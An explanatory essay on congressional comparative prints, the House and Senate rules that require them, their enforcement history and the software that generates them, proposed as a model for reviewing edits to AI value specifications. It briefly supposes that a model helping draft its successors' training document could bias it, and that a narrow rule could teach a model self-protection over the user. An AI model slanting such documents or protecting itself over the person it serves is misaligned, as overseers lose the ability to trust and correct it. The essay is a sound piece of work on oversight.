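# Comparative prints in lawmaking as a model for reviewing changes to AI value specifications

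## Why the text of an amendment can hide its effect

A comparative print shows existing law with a bill's proposed deletions and insertions marked in place, usually with the old words struck through and the new ones in italics. In the US Congress, House and Senate rules (the Ramseyer rule and the Cordon rule) require committees to supply one for bills that amend existing statutes, and other legislatures use related devices. Many bills change the law through editing instructions, and a person who reads only the instructions cannot tell what the law will be afterwards. Companies that develop AI models now have a version of the same problem, because they shape their models' behaviour partly through long documents and somebody has to approve the revisions.

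### A one-word amendment

Suppose that a legislator receives the following bill, which amends an invented statute called the Public Wells Act.

> SECTION 1. Section 4 of the Public Wells Act is amended, in subsection (b)(2), by striking "and" and inserting "or".

The legislator learns that one conjunction will replace another somewhere in a law about wells. The change could correct the grammar or reverse the section's policy, and even a careful reading of the bill won't show which. Here is section 4 with the same change marked in place.

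> SEC. 4. CLOSURE OF PUBLIC WELLS.
>
> (a) The Commissioner may close a public well if a test finds contamination in its water.
>
> (b) The Commissioner may not close a well under subsection (a) unless—
>
> (1) the Commissioner has given the county 30 days' notice; and
>
> (2) a second test has confirmed the contamination ~~and~~ *or* the residents have another source of drinking water.

Under existing law, the Commissioner can close a well only if a second test confirms the first and residents have another source of water. Under the bill, either condition is enough. A county whose only well fails two tests could lose its only supply. Where residents have another source, the Commissioner could close a well after a single test, which might be wrong. A legislator might favour one result and oppose the other, but cannot form either view without seeing the sentence that the bill edits.

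The line in the bill is an amendatory instruction, which orders an edit to existing law. In *Understanding Federal Legislation*, a guide for members of Congress and their staff, Killion (2021) gives the standard federal form as a citation to the existing section followed by "is amended by" and the edit. Real bills usually have a title that gives some idea of their aim. For example, a bill that Congress passed in 2016 struck and inserted words in a section of the federal code on government employees, and its title gave the purpose as extending a kind of law enforcement pay to the border agency's air and marine staff. Such a title doesn't explain the edit, and Killion advises readers to consult the statute to understand the changes fully.

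Even the marked sentence may not be enough to show an amendment's effect. Drafters distinguish words "inside the quotes", which will become part of the existing statute, from words "outside the quotes", which stand alone in the bill. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) points out that new words inside the quotes fall under all the definitions and general rules that already govern that part of the statute. If the Public Wells Act defined a "source of drinking water" to include bottled water delivered once a week, the "or" would be much more dangerous than it looks in section 4 alone.

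A bill can also change the law without ordering any edit. Suppose the wells bill had a second section:

> SEC. 2. Until January 1, 2030, the Commissioner may close a public well without notice to the county.

This is a free-standing provision, which makes new law without ordering an edit to any existing text, though it may change how existing law works. The text of section 4 would still require 30 days' notice, with nothing marked, even though the Commissioner had no duty to give it. Drafters can have a legitimate reason to write a bill this way. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel suggests that they may want to keep temporary provisions out of an existing statute to avoid cluttering it. But a reader of the marked statute would see the change only if the bill made it by amending the statute's text.

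In 1963, the House considered a bill that set a new expiry date for a commission building a war memorial, but the section setting the date did not mention the existing expiry clause. The committee's comparative print showed the old clause as unchanged. Frank Bow of Ohio objected that this broke the House rule, since the bill plainly changed when the commission would end. *Comparative Prints; The Ramseyer Rule* in Deschler's Precedents, a collection of House rulings, reports that the Speaker overruled Bow because the section did not "amend existing law specifically". Bow seems to have been right about the bill's effect, but the Speaker also seems to have been right that it did not amend the clause's text, and a comparative print shows only changes to the text.

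### Which version a display compares with which

A redline is any text marked to show how it differs from an earlier version. Every comparative print is therefore a redline, but many redlines don't show changes to existing law. The Clerk of the House's *Comparative Print Project* (2021), a progress report on software for House staff, treats a comparison of two versions of a bill as a different product from a comparison of current law with current law as a bill would change it. If a committee's second draft of the wells bill keeps the instruction about "or" and changes only the date in section 2, a redline against the first draft will mark the date but not the instruction, and a reader could mistake that redline for a complete account of what the bill does.

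A display's base text is the version against which it shows changes. The House uses the title "Comparative Print" loosely, applying it also to comparisons between two documents. One such *Comparative Print*, computer-generated from rules texts of the 117th and 118th Congresses, does identify its "base document" at the top, where it also has a key to the type styles and a notice that nobody has reviewed it for accuracy.

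Finding the current text of a statute can take work. The government prints each new federal law once and never updates that printing when Congress later amends the law. In an example from the drafters' guide of the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, a reader who looks up the opening provision on leave in the original printing of the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993 will miss two subparagraphs that later statutes added. The United States Code, which arranges federal law by subject, does include later amendments, but for many subjects the Code is only a restatement, and a bill has to amend the underlying statute instead. The Office therefore keeps its own updated compilations. A legislator who correctly applied a bill's instructions to an outdated printing could still misread what the law would become.

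### The path of a bill, and the committee report

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual path of a US bill. A member of the House or Senate introduces the bill, and the chamber refers it to a committee. Most bills get no further. If the committee's chair takes one up, the members may hold a markup, a meeting at which they vote on amendments and sometimes replace the whole text. A majority of the committee can then report the bill to the full chamber, which may debate it, amend it again and pass it. The other chamber must agree to identical text. When the two disagree, they either trade amendments or appoint a conference committee of members from both chambers to write a compromise, and each chamber then votes on it. The agreed text goes to the President to sign or veto. Many bills skip stages or take them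 in a different order.

A committee report is the written explanation that accompanies a bill from the committee to the chamber. *House Committee Reports* (Hudiburg and Davis, 2022) lists what House rules and statutes require in these reports. Most explain why the committee thinks the bill is necessary, what it would cost, how members voted in committee and what specific changes it would make in existing law. The changes appear in a comparative print, which by custom goes near the end. When Christian Ramseyer of Iowa proposed requiring the print in the House in 1929, he told his colleagues that neither bills nor reports showed members "just what specific changes" a bill would make in a statute.

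The print shows the bill as the committee reported it, so it cannot reflect words that members add later on the floor or in conference. For some decades, committees compared existing law with the bill as its sponsor had introduced it, even after rewriting it in markup, so the print could be out of date before the bill reached the floor. According to Deschler's Precedents, House Rules Committee chairman Howard Smith said in 1961 that such a print was "not of any use to the Members" who wanted to know what they were voting on, and the House changed the rule to require a comparison of existing law with the bill as the committee had amended it.

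Members may also have little time to work out the changes themselves. Most bills that reach the House floor do so under a procedure that, according to the Congressional Research Service, allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote.

### Documents that set an AI model's values

A value specification is a document that states how an AI model should behave and what it should value. Developers use it to train or evaluate the model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. The Model Spec contains many explicit rules and defaults, each with a level of authority that determines who can override it, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes its main readers as human. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly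 for Claude itself, and they generally prefer explaining their reasons and cultivating judgment to laying down rules. Both companies expect to keep revising their documents. The current Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026, when OpenAI reorganized its guidance around five underlying values, as its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains.

These documents affect a model largely through training. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages, and Claude uses it to produce training material, including conversations where the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. The rankings show most directly how an edit could change a model's behavior. A model judges which of two answers to the same request better fits the document, and later training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. If an editor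 changes the passage that decided the comparison, the ranking may flip, and the next model will be trained to favor answers like the one previously rejected.

The second route is evaluation. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios that tries to cover as many of the Model Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of examples, and it uses them to find where models' behavior differs from the text. An edit to the text therefore changes both how models are meant to behave and the standard they are scored against. In its results for successive models, OpenAI attributes a small part of the apparent improvement to scoring older models against newer policies.

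The comparison with legislation is imperfect here. A federal statute takes effect on enactment unless Congress provides otherwise, but a new sentence in a value specification doesn't automatically change how a model behaves. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec: training can lag behind a revision, it can accidentally teach inconsistent behaviour, it cannot cover every situation, and a model can generalize from it in unintended ways. Anthropic also warns readers about the gap between its intentions and what its models do. A redline of a value specification can therefore show what the developer has decided to aim for, but not, by itself, how the model's answers will change.

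### Approving a text that someone else drafted

A consequential edit is one that changes outcomes in cases that matter, however few words it touches. The "or" in the Public Wells Act is an example. Renumbering every section of the Act would change far more of the text, but it would not affect any outcomes if the drafter also corrected the cross-references.

An amendment to a value specification can hide its effect in similar ways. In the Model Spec, truthfulness is a default at the "user" level, so only an explicit instruction can override it, while defaults at the "guideline" level, such as tone, can shift with context. If an editor changed the label on truthfulness from "user" to "guideline", the section on truthfulness would read exactly as before, but a model trained on the revision might start to slant the facts for people who never asked it to. Askell and colleagues warn that training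 on a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how a model understands itself. They give the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even where this does not serve the person. They worry that a model could learn from this rule that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. If they are right, a reviewer might have to treat even a single added rule as potentially consequential.

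In both lawmaking and AI specifications, the people who approve a text are often not the people who drafted it, so they don't start out knowing which words changed. Members of Congress vote on language from legislative counsel and committee staff, and Killion notes that executive agencies and interest groups may supply text too. At OpenAI, dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec, and Askell and colleagues list "several Claude models" among the constitution's authors. An approver who receives only the finished document can compare it with the old one from memory, which is impractical for a long text, or rely on the drafter's summary. But a summary contains only what the drafter thought worth mentioning, and the drafter's judgment is part of what the approver is supposed to check. The August 2026 entry on the Model Spec in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes the main revisions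 and then adds "a few other small changes and copy edits". That description may be fair, but nobody can confirm it from the note. When the October version appeared, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, worked from a marked comparison prepared for the purpose. He found that many passages had been moved or reworded, and judged most of the line edits to be improvements.

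Reviewers need a marked text whether the drafter is a person or a model. But a model can produce revisions faster than people can read them, and a model that helps write the document used to train its successors could bias that document without anyone intending it. A marked text shows an edit whatever the reason for it, so a reviewer can ask why "and" became "or" without first deciding whether the drafter was careless or did it on purpose.

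Missing such an edit can do harm because it may not be corrected later. Courts will repair an obvious slip, such as a cross-reference to a paragraph that does not exist, but the Supreme Court has told lower courts to presume that Congress "says what it means". The amended wells statute contains no obvious error, so a court would probably enforce it as written. A developer can revise its document again, but by then it may have trained a model on the version nobody examined closely and released it.

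None of this establishes that reviewers who receive a marked text will notice the edit that matters. A struck-through "and" is easy to miss on the two-hundredth page of a report, and a reader who trusts the markings may stop looking for changes made elsewhere. Do required displays help reviewers catch consequential edits? If so, what should an equivalent rule for value specifications require developers to show, against which base text, and to whom?

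## What the House and Senate rules require, and how they are enforced

Congress has adopted three rules that require comparative prints for bills that change statutes, and two of them remain in force.

| Rule | When it applies | What members receive | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramseyer rule (House Rule XIII, clause 3(e)) | A House committee reports a bill that amends or repeals a statute | Existing law, marked with the changes in the bill as the committee recommends it | In force since 1929 |
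| Cordon rule (Senate Rule XXVI, paragraph 12) | A Senate committee reports such a bill | The same, unless the committee states that it must skip the print to save time | In force |
| Clause 12 of House Rule XXI | The House is about to consider a bill on the floor | For a bill that amends or repeals a statute, existing law marked with the changes; for any bill rewritten since a committee reported it, the committee's text marked with the changes | Adopted 2017, repealed 2021 |

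### The Ramseyer rule

The House adopted Christian Ramseyer's proposal on January 28, 1929. Deschler's Precedents records a complaint from Henry Allen Cooper of Wisconsin, who would have preferred a law requiring a comparative print of every bill introduced in either chamber. Under Ramseyer's version, committees don't have to prepare prints for the many bills that never leave committee, but a bill that skips committee can come to the floor without one.

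The current wording appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Rule XIII*, printed in the annotated rules manual for the 118th Congress (2023–2024). The rule applies to any committee that reports a bill "proposing to repeal or amend a statute or part thereof". For a repeal, the committee must print "the entire text of each section" that would be repealed. For an amendment, it must supply "a comparative print of each amendment to the entire text of a section". Either text can appear in the report or in an accompanying document. The committee must show omissions and insertions by "appropriate typographical devices", which leaves it some choice of style. In 1957, for example, one committee put its deletions in black brackets.

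The words "entire text" are recent. For most of the rule's history, a committee was allowed to print just the part of a section that the bill would change. In 1966 John Bell Williams of Mississippi objected to a print that left out two subsections of a section on jurors in the District of Columbia. One of the printed subsections began "Except as provided by this section", and Williams asked how members could tell what the section provided "when the section is not set out". The Speaker of the House ruled that the print was sufficient.

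The House later moved toward Williams's position. It amended the rule in 2013 to require more of the surrounding text, and in 2015 to require the full text of any section a bill would amend. In 2017 it told committees to combine the full text and the marked changes in a single print. A committee reporting the wells bill would now have to print all of section 4 of the Public Wells Act, including the notice requirement, even though the bill changes only one word. If the definition of a "source of drinking water" were in section 2, the committee would not have to print it, because the rule covers only the sections a bill would amend.

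### Which bills count as amending a statute

Whether the Ramseyer rule covers a provision depends more on the provision's wording than on its effect. According to the notes in the U.S. House of Representatives' manual, the rule applies only if a bill specifically seeks to repeal or amend an existing law. A presiding officer ruled in 1931 that the bill has to amend the statute "in terms", and that a general reference to the statute's subject is not enough.

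Speaker John McCormack's 1963 ruling against Frank Bow on the war memorial commission followed from this. The section at issue amended no statute, so the committee had no changes to mark. McCormack therefore did not have to reject an older ruling that seemed to support Bow, which held that a report violates the rule if it fails to show even one "minor and obvious change" in existing law.

The House had argued the question at greater length in June 1957, over the bill that became the Civil Rights Act of that year. The bill created a commission and exempted its members, volunteers and advisers from several federal conflict-of-interest statutes. It also added an Assistant Attorney General to the Justice Department. Howard Smith of Virginia, a leading opponent of the bill, objected that the committee's report had not shown either provision as a change in existing law. Smith argued that the existing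 statutes fixed the number of Assistant Attorneys General and required them to be lawyers. Emanuel Celler of New York, who managed the bill, replied that when Congress waives a statute, "you do not change the provisions of that statute".

Speaker Sam Rayburn sided with Celler on both points. According to Deschler's Precedents, Rayburn reasoned that the exemption was "simply a waiver of the statute" and that the section on the new post did not amend any specific law "because it does not refer to any".

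Committees can apply Rayburn's approach because anyone can tell whether a bill orders an edit to a statute by reading the bill. To decide whether a bill changes how some existing statute operates, a committee might have to search the whole of federal law, and members could argue about the answer indefinitely. But Rayburn's approach doesn't help readers in cases like Smith's. The print in 1957 would not have shown members that a group of officials was about to become exempt from conflict-of-interest law. The second section of the wells bill, on closing wells without notice, would be left out of the print for the same reason. A drafter could write a change this way to keep it out of the print, although nothing in these rulings suggests that anyone had.

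Two later rulings further narrowed the rule's practical reach. In 1961 Rayburn held that it did not cover a bill on the admission of evidence in the District of Columbia's courts. Smith, now on the other side of the argument, had pointed out that the bill was directed at court rules, not a statute. In 1964 James O'Hara of Michigan objected to a bill limiting federal courts' power to hear cases about how states apportion their legislatures. He contended that it amended title 28 of the United States Code and that members had no comparative print. McCormack overruled the objection because the House had discharged the Judiciary Committee (taken the bill away before the committee reported it). The rule applies only when a committee reports a bill, so a bill that no committee has reported can expressly amend a statute and still reach the House floor without a print.

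The House has one requirement aimed at indirect changes. Since 1975, the Appropriations Committee's report on a general appropriation bill has had to include "a concise statement" of the effect of any provision that "directly or indirectly changes the application of existing law". Unlike the Ramseyer rule, this requirement covers free-standing provisions. But it produces a description instead of a marked text, so readers depend on the committee to notice the effect and describe it fairly. It also covers only one committee's bills.

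The House has applied the same distinction to its own rules as to statutes. When the Rules Committee proposes to amend a standing rule of the House, it must supply a comparative print of the rule. In 1975 Speaker Carl Albert held that this requirement did not apply to a resolution that only waived rules temporarily for particular business.

### Text rewritten after the committee reports

Since 1961 a committee's print has had to reflect the bill with the committee's amendments. In January 1962 Adam Clayton Powell of New York asked the House to let the Education and Labor Committee file a supplemental report on a bill, because the committee had filed its first report before the House changed the rule.

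A bill's text can change again between the committee and the floor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Offering an Amendment on the House Floor Under a Structured Rule*, updated in June 2026, the House usually takes up major legislation in two steps. It first adopts a special rule, a resolution from the Rules Committee that sets the terms of debate, and then considers the bill on those terms. The special rule can also replace the text that the committee reported. This is now common, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Committee Adjustment in the Modern House*, and the new text is often a "Rules Committee print". Despite the name, this is a new version of the bill and not a comparative print. The House Rules Committee's *Rules Committee Prints* lists those for the current Congress, including the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025.

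The Ramseyer rule does not require a new print at this point, because it applies when a committee reports a bill, and the committee has already done that. Under a similar 1986 precedent in the House manual, the Rules Committee may put forward the text of a different bill as a substitute for the reported one, and members cannot object that the new text has not been available for the required period, because that requirement covers only the reported measure. The precedent is about waiting periods, but the wording of the Ramseyer rule seems to lead to the same result for prints.

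Suppose a committee reports the wells bill with a print showing that "and" will become "or". A week later, the Rules Committee issues a new version of the bill with a different instruction. A redline of the two versions would look like this.

> Section 4 of the Public Wells Act is amended, in subsection (b)(2), by striking ~~"and" and inserting "or"~~ *"and the residents have another source of drinking water"*.

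Under the committee's version, the Commissioner could close a well if a second test confirmed the contamination or if residents had another source of water. Under the new version, the Commissioner would always need the second test, whether or not residents had another source. A member who relied on the committee's print would therefore misunderstand the bill. The redline would show that the instruction had changed, but the member would have to go back to the statute to work out the effect. To see the effect directly, the member would need a new print comparing existing law with the new version.

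### The floor-stage rule of 2017

In January 2017 the House adopted a rule, reproduced in Budget Counsel's *Clause 12 of Rule XXI*, that would have given members two comparison documents. Before the House could consider a bill that amended a statute, a public House website had to carry an "easily searchable electronic comparative print" showing how the bill would change current law. The same applied to an amendment that replaced a bill's entire text. If the House was going to consider a text different from the one a committee had reported, the website also had to carry a document marking the differences.

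Hudiburg (2021), in *House Rules Changes Affecting Floor Proceedings in the 117th Congress (2021-2022)*, notes that clause 12 extended to bills that no committee had reported, so it would have covered a statutory amendment in a bill like the one O'Hara objected to in 1964. The comparison with current law still applied only to measures "proposing to repeal or amend a statute", the Ramseyer rule's phrase, so it probably did not reveal waivers and other free-standing provisions. It also had to be complete only "to the greatest extent practicable". Clause 12 required the second document for any reported bill whose text had changed, whether or not the bill amended a statute. That document would have marked a waiver added after the committee stage, but not one already in the committee's text. Under the Rules Committee's explanation, the House had until the end of 2017 to start supplying the prints.

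The House removed the clause on January 4, 2021, in a rules package that passed 217 to 206. *House Report 117-709*, the Rules Committee's survey of that Congress, records the removal but gives no reason. The same package directed House committees and officers to keep working toward software that would let all House staff create comparative prints. That directive may have made comparisons easier to get, but it did not entitle members to one before voting.

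The U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* (2021) shows that the House then reused clause 12 of Rule XXI for a requirement about committee consideration of bills, so an old citation to that clause can mislead. The manual for the following Congress describes the comparative print requirement as "former." The Ramseyer rule was unaffected.

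The Rules Committee still publishes some comparisons. On November 21, 2025, it posted a *Comparative Print* marking the differences between a bill as reported by the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Rules Committee's new version. The Rules Committee's *Bill Text*, a running list of documents, includes another comparative print next to a more recent Rules Committee print. These match the second of the two documents that clause 12 required. Like the redline of the wells bill above, they compare one bill with another, so they do not update the reporting committee's comparison with existing law.

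### Objecting on the House floor

The House enforces the Ramseyer rule through points of order, which are members' formal objections that the chamber is breaking one of its rules. The presiding officer decides whether each objection is right. If no member objects, the House can consider a bill whose comparative print is defective or missing.

A successful objection can delay a bill considerably. In May 1937, Jesse Wolcott of Michigan objected to a bill to amend the charter of the National Education Association. Speaker William Bankhead replied that "a very casual reading of the report" showed that the committee had not complied. When Wolcott insisted on the objection, the bill automatically went back to the committee. According to the U.S. House of Representatives, a committee that gets a bill back this way has to consider and report it again as if it had never filed a report. The threat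 of a successful objection can be enough to make a bill's manager back down. In 1959, after H. R. Gross of Iowa objected to the report on a bill about parking at the District of Columbia's stadium, the bill's manager withdrew the motion to consider it and got the House's consent to send it back to committee.

Members have only a short time to object. The House debates many bills in the Committee of the Whole, which consists of all the members sitting under simpler procedures. A member must object when another member moves that the House go into the Committee of the Whole, before it does so. In 1968 Paul Findley of Illinois objected during debate on the special rule for a farm bill, which was too early. In 1941 John Taber of New York waited until the end of general debate, which was too late. Taber may have had a strong case, since the measure described its provisions as "amendatory of and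 supplementary to" an existing farm law, but the chairman never considered it.

Williams had even more trouble objecting to another civil rights bill in 1966. He had given Speaker McCormack and the Parliamentarian copies of his objection in advance. When Celler moved to take up the bill, Williams shouted for recognition, but McCormack did not hear him, and the House went into the Committee of the Whole. Richard Bolling of Missouri, who was presiding, said he was "powerless" to hear the objection. Members appealed his decision and lost by 139 votes to 101. Williams then moved that the Committee of the Whole rise, which would return members to the House proper, and won by 168 to 144. McCormack explained that there had been "too much noise", agreed to hear the objection, and overruled it.

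Deschler's Precedents describes in some detail 13 objections to committee reports under the Ramseyer rule, from 1937 to 1968. A Speaker upheld only Wolcott's, and Gross's stadium objection led to a voluntary withdrawal. Four others failed because the rule did not cover the provision or the bill, one because it came too late, and one because of a waiver. In the remaining five, the Speaker accepted the committee's print or a loose substitute for one. These are notable rulings rather than a sample of all objections, so the proportions don't mean much, and the House manual also cites older cases in which bills went back to committee. Still, the rulings show that a Speaker could be very lenient in applying the rule.

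### "Substantial compliance"

The earliest of the five was the only one in which the Speaker appears to have checked the committee's work closely. In January 1938 Wright Patman of Texas objected to the report on a bill about retirement pay for military officers. The committee had not prepared a print, but its report included a letter from a General Hines that set out one amendment in italics. Patman argued that the letter was a month older than the report, that the bill had changed in the meantime, and that nothing in the letter indicated whether it covered every amendment. Speaker Bankhead examined the bill "with considerable care" and concluded that the amendment in the letter was the only specific change to existing law. Because the rule allowed a committee to use an accompanying document, he found "substantial compliance".

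Later presiding officers kept the phrase but checked less. In 1940 Jere Cooper of Tennessee, presiding in the Speaker's place, ruled that the chair had no duty to analyze every word of existing law and that an effort to comply was enough. McCormack relied on Cooper's ruling in July 1965, when the House took up a bill to repeal section 14(b) of the National Labor Relations Act, which lets states ban agreements that require workers to join a union. Robert Griffin of Michigan had found a one-word error in the print, which had "constitution of law" where the bill had "any constitution or law of any State".

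McCormack overruled the objection because the committee had "made a substantial effort to comply". The result seems sensible, since hardly anyone would misunderstand the bill because of that misprint and sending it back would have delayed it by weeks. But the ruling was based on the committee's effort, not on whether the error could mislead anyone. By the same reasoning, a Speaker could accept a print of the wells bill that left the "and" in place, if the committee had tried to get it right.

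Williams's objection a year later had more substance, though part of it was trivial, such as a complaint that the print abbreviated "United States Code". The bill added a section to the Civil Rights Act of 1960 about records that election officials had to keep "under section 301" of that Act, but the print showed only a row of asterisks in place of section 301. Celler answered that the committee did not have to print section 301 because the bill did not change it. Joe Waggonner of Louisiana asked whether the rules really allowed merely substantial compliance. McCormack replied that they did, since the chair "is not in a position to analyze every word", and observed that about 18 pages of the report dealt with changes in existing law. Today's rule would probably not have helped Williams with section 301 either, because it requires the full text only of sections that a bill amends or repeals.

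The ruling that is hardest to defend came in July 1968, when Findley finally raised the objection to the farm bill at the right time. He listed four kinds of error. Three concerned punctuation, typography and the marking of omitted sections. The fourth was that the committee had not marked one of the bill's 28 changes of date. A new date can decide whether a program continues or ends, and a member who relied on the print would have thought that one provision kept its old date. The 27 correct markings may have made this worse by giving the member good reason to think the committee had marked every change. McCormack noted that the report had 22 pages on changes in existing law and overruled the objection.

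Leniency is defensible because a Speaker has to rule from the chair, often within minutes, on a long and technical document, and the members who complain may want to stop the bill for other reasons. If any misplaced comma could send a bill back, opponents would have a strong incentive to look for trivial errors. A Speaker could excuse harmless errors without also excusing unmarked changes to the law, but would have to decide which errors were harmless, and McCormack declined to do that. In practice, this left the accuracy of prints mostly to the committees that prepared them.

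The notes on the Ramseyer rule in the 118th Congress's manual still cite the 1966 and 1968 rulings but cite no later ruling on whether a print was good enough, possibly because committees now have easier ways to deal with a bad print before anyone can object to it.

### Corrections and waivers

Powell needed the House's consent to file a supplemental report in 1962, but since a reform act of 1970, committees have been able to file one without consent to correct technical errors in their reports. According to the U.S. House of Representatives, members must generally have the supplement for 72 hours before the House considers the bill, as with the original report. A supplement can't fix a substantial violation. If a member successfully objects to such a violation, the bill goes back to committee.

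The House can also waive the rule for a particular bill. In March 1945 John Cochran of Missouri reported a bill to repeal 64 laws that required various reports to Congress. The committee would have had to print all 64 laws, so Cochran asked for unanimous consent to skip this to save money, manpower and paper. He promised that the committee's report would explain every item, and nobody objected. This was probably reasonable, because a good description can give members most of what they need when a bill repeals a law outright, whereas the effect of a small amendment may depend on the exact words around it.

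The House can do the same thing by majority vote through a special rule. In February 1949 Francis Case of South Dakota objected to a spending bill that repealed a title of one earlier act and several provisos in another. He had "diligently searched the entire report" and could not find the text to be repealed. But the House had already voted to consider the bill "notwithstanding any rule of the House to the contrary", and to waive all points of order against it. Case cited a precedent from about 1930 under which a special rule did not set aside the Ramseyer rule unless it did so specifically. Rayburn answered that the Ramseyer rule was a House rule like any other, so the general wording covered it.

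Rayburn's ruling made the Ramseyer rule easy to avoid. A majority that wants to pass a bill can set the requirement aside without mentioning it. It can do this before the opposition can object, because the House votes on the special rule first and a member can raise the objection only when the bill itself comes up. Bankhead's 1937 remedy is then unavailable, even if the print is bad.

The Rules Committee has placed a modest check on itself. Its rules for the 117th Congress, reprinted in the committee's survey, required the report on a special rule to include "an accurate explanation of any waivers of points of order" and required the committee to compile all known waivers at the end of the Congress. If the committee follows these rules, members can find out that a bill needs a waiver of the Ramseyer rule before they vote to grant one, but the explanation does not give them the missing print.

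### The Cordon rule

The Senate's rule is named after Guy Cordon, a senator from Oregon in the 1940s and 1950s. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Reports*, a chapter of the manual *Riddick's Senate Procedure*, gives the text. A committee that reports a bill amending or repealing a statute must provide the text of anything the bill would repeal. For amendments, it must provide a comparative print that uses struck-through type and italics, parallel columns or another suitable device. The print must show the changes the bill would make if enacted "in the form recommended by the committee", so it reflects the committee's amendments, as the House's print has done since 1961. The Senate has not copied the House's newer language about the entire text of a section, so its committees need to show only "the statute or part thereof" that a bill would amend.

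The main difference is that a Senate committee can excuse itself from supplying the print. The last sentence of the paragraph allows this if the committee's report states that, in the committee's opinion, dispensing with the print is necessary "to expedite the business of the Senate". A House committee needs the House to agree, by unanimous consent or by adopting a special rule.

The committee does not have to give reasons either. The preceding paragraph of the same Senate rule is stricter about cost estimates, which it requires from most committees. A committee that omits the estimate must include "a statement of the reasons" why it was impracticable. If the report contains neither the estimate nor the reasons, the Senate may not consider the bill if any senator objects. The paragraph on comparative prints has no such provision. A point of order about a missing print would also be hard to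 win against a committee that had made the required statement, because the rule requires only the committee's opinion.

The *Standing Rules of the Senate* also allow committees to correct technical errors in a supplemental report. The Senate generally cannot consider a bill until senators have had the committee's report for two days, but the majority and minority leaders can agree to waive this requirement. A Senate bill can therefore move quickly without a print, and this is when senators would have the least opportunity to work out its changes for themselves. The committee's statement still leaves a public record, so readers can tell a bill whose committee skipped the print from one that amended no statute.

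## How a comparative print is produced

House committee experts have spent weeks producing the comparative print for a single large bill, applying thousands of amendments to hundreds of statutes (Mador-Haim and Hershowitz, 2023, *Executing United States Bills into Law*). House staff now do much of this work with the Comparative Print Suite, software that Mador-Haim and Hershowitz helped develop.

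The suite shows how a bill would change existing law and how two versions of a bill differ. For the first task, it has to interpret the bill's amendatory instructions and apply them to the text of the statute. The second only requires comparing two complete texts, which a program can do without interpreting either.

### Carrying out a bill's instructions

Drafters often write bills as what First Branch Forecast's *Improving Congressional Tech* (2022) calls "directions to an unseen drafter", and they can word the same direction in many ways. An older House tool searched for fixed patterns of words, so it could fail when a drafter varied the phrasing slightly. Programmers had to add a pattern for each new form.

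To build something more flexible, the developers studied 28,014 bills and resolutions from 2005 to early 2018. They left out bills that never got past introduction, because later versions follow more standard drafting. The rest contained 284,094 amendatory phrases. The Clerk of the House told a 2021 conference on parliamentary technology that 4,910 different phrases remained after the developers set aside quoted text and section numbers. Programming each one separately would have been very hard, but 130 keywords, such as "striking", "inserting", "before" and "paragraph", covered 97% of the phrases. The developers therefore defined what each keyword means and how keywords combine, so the software can often interpret new phrases.

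The Clerk of the House divides the work into four steps: recognizing an instruction, interpreting it, retrieving the law and executing the edit. Take the first section of the wells bill, which amends section 4 of the Public Wells Act, in subsection (b)(2), by striking "and" and inserting "or". The software recognizes this as an instruction because it contains the words "is amended". It then translates the English into two small computer languages, one for citations and one for edits. The result would look roughly like this:

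```
select (law("Public Wells Act"):section("4"));
select subsection("(b)"); select paragraph("(2)");
strike search("and"); insert "or";
```

The first two lines identify the provision and the third gives the edit. Next, the software retrieves paragraph (2) from a database of current law. The team had to build this database because, as the Clerk of the House reported in 2020, no up-to-date, machine-readable collection of everything Congress can amend existed before the project. The database keeps dated versions, so the software can apply a bill to the law as it stood on a particular day.

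Finally, the software searches paragraph (2) for "and", finds it once and replaces it. If the drafter had cited all of subsection (b), the search would have found it twice, since paragraph (1) also ends in "and". Drafters who want to change every instance normally write "each place it appears". Without that phrase, the software treats a second match as a likely mistake and produces a warning or an error. A person making the change by hand might pick the "and" that made sense and never notice that the instruction was ambiguous.

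In real bills, one instruction may renumber a series of paragraphs and the next may amend "paragraph (9), as so redesignated", so the software has to make the edits in the right order. H.R. 6901, a bill from the 115th Congress that the Clerk used as a demonstration, is 14 pages long but has 48 provisions that amend four titles of the United States Code and a section of the E-Government Act. The suite lists these five laws separately and gathers all the edits to each one, wherever they occur in the bill.

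### When an edit fails

The suite displays a notice when it cannot carry out an instruction. The Clerk of the House lists four possible causes, which the wells bill can illustrate.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Drafting error | The bill cites subsection (d) of section 4, which does not exist |
| Missing or outdated law | The database has no copy of the Public Wells Act, or lacks a recent amendment to it |
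| Unsupported instruction | The bill words the edit in a way that the software cannot process |
| Amendment already made | Congress has enacted the bill, and the database already has "or" |

The last cause can be confusing because nothing is wrong with the bill or the software. The Clerk of the House gave the example of S. 475, the 2021 bill that added Juneteenth to the statutory list of federal holidays. Someone who ran the comparison a day after the Code's editors updated the list would have received a failure notice.

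The notices help drafters find mistakes while they can still correct them. Readers of the finished print can also see from the notices that an unmarked provision may have an amendment the software could not apply. Someone has to investigate each notice and, if the instruction is sound, make the edit by hand.

Mador-Haim and Hershowitz report that, for the 117th Congress (2021–2022), the software parsed 94.5% of 194,151 amendments but completed only 69%. It could not find the cited law in 12% of cases, and in another 11% it found the law but could not make the edit. Parsing the English therefore caused fewer failures than problems with the law database and mismatches between the bill and the statute. The 69% also understates the software's quality, since edits often fail because the drafter made a typo or two amendments conflict.

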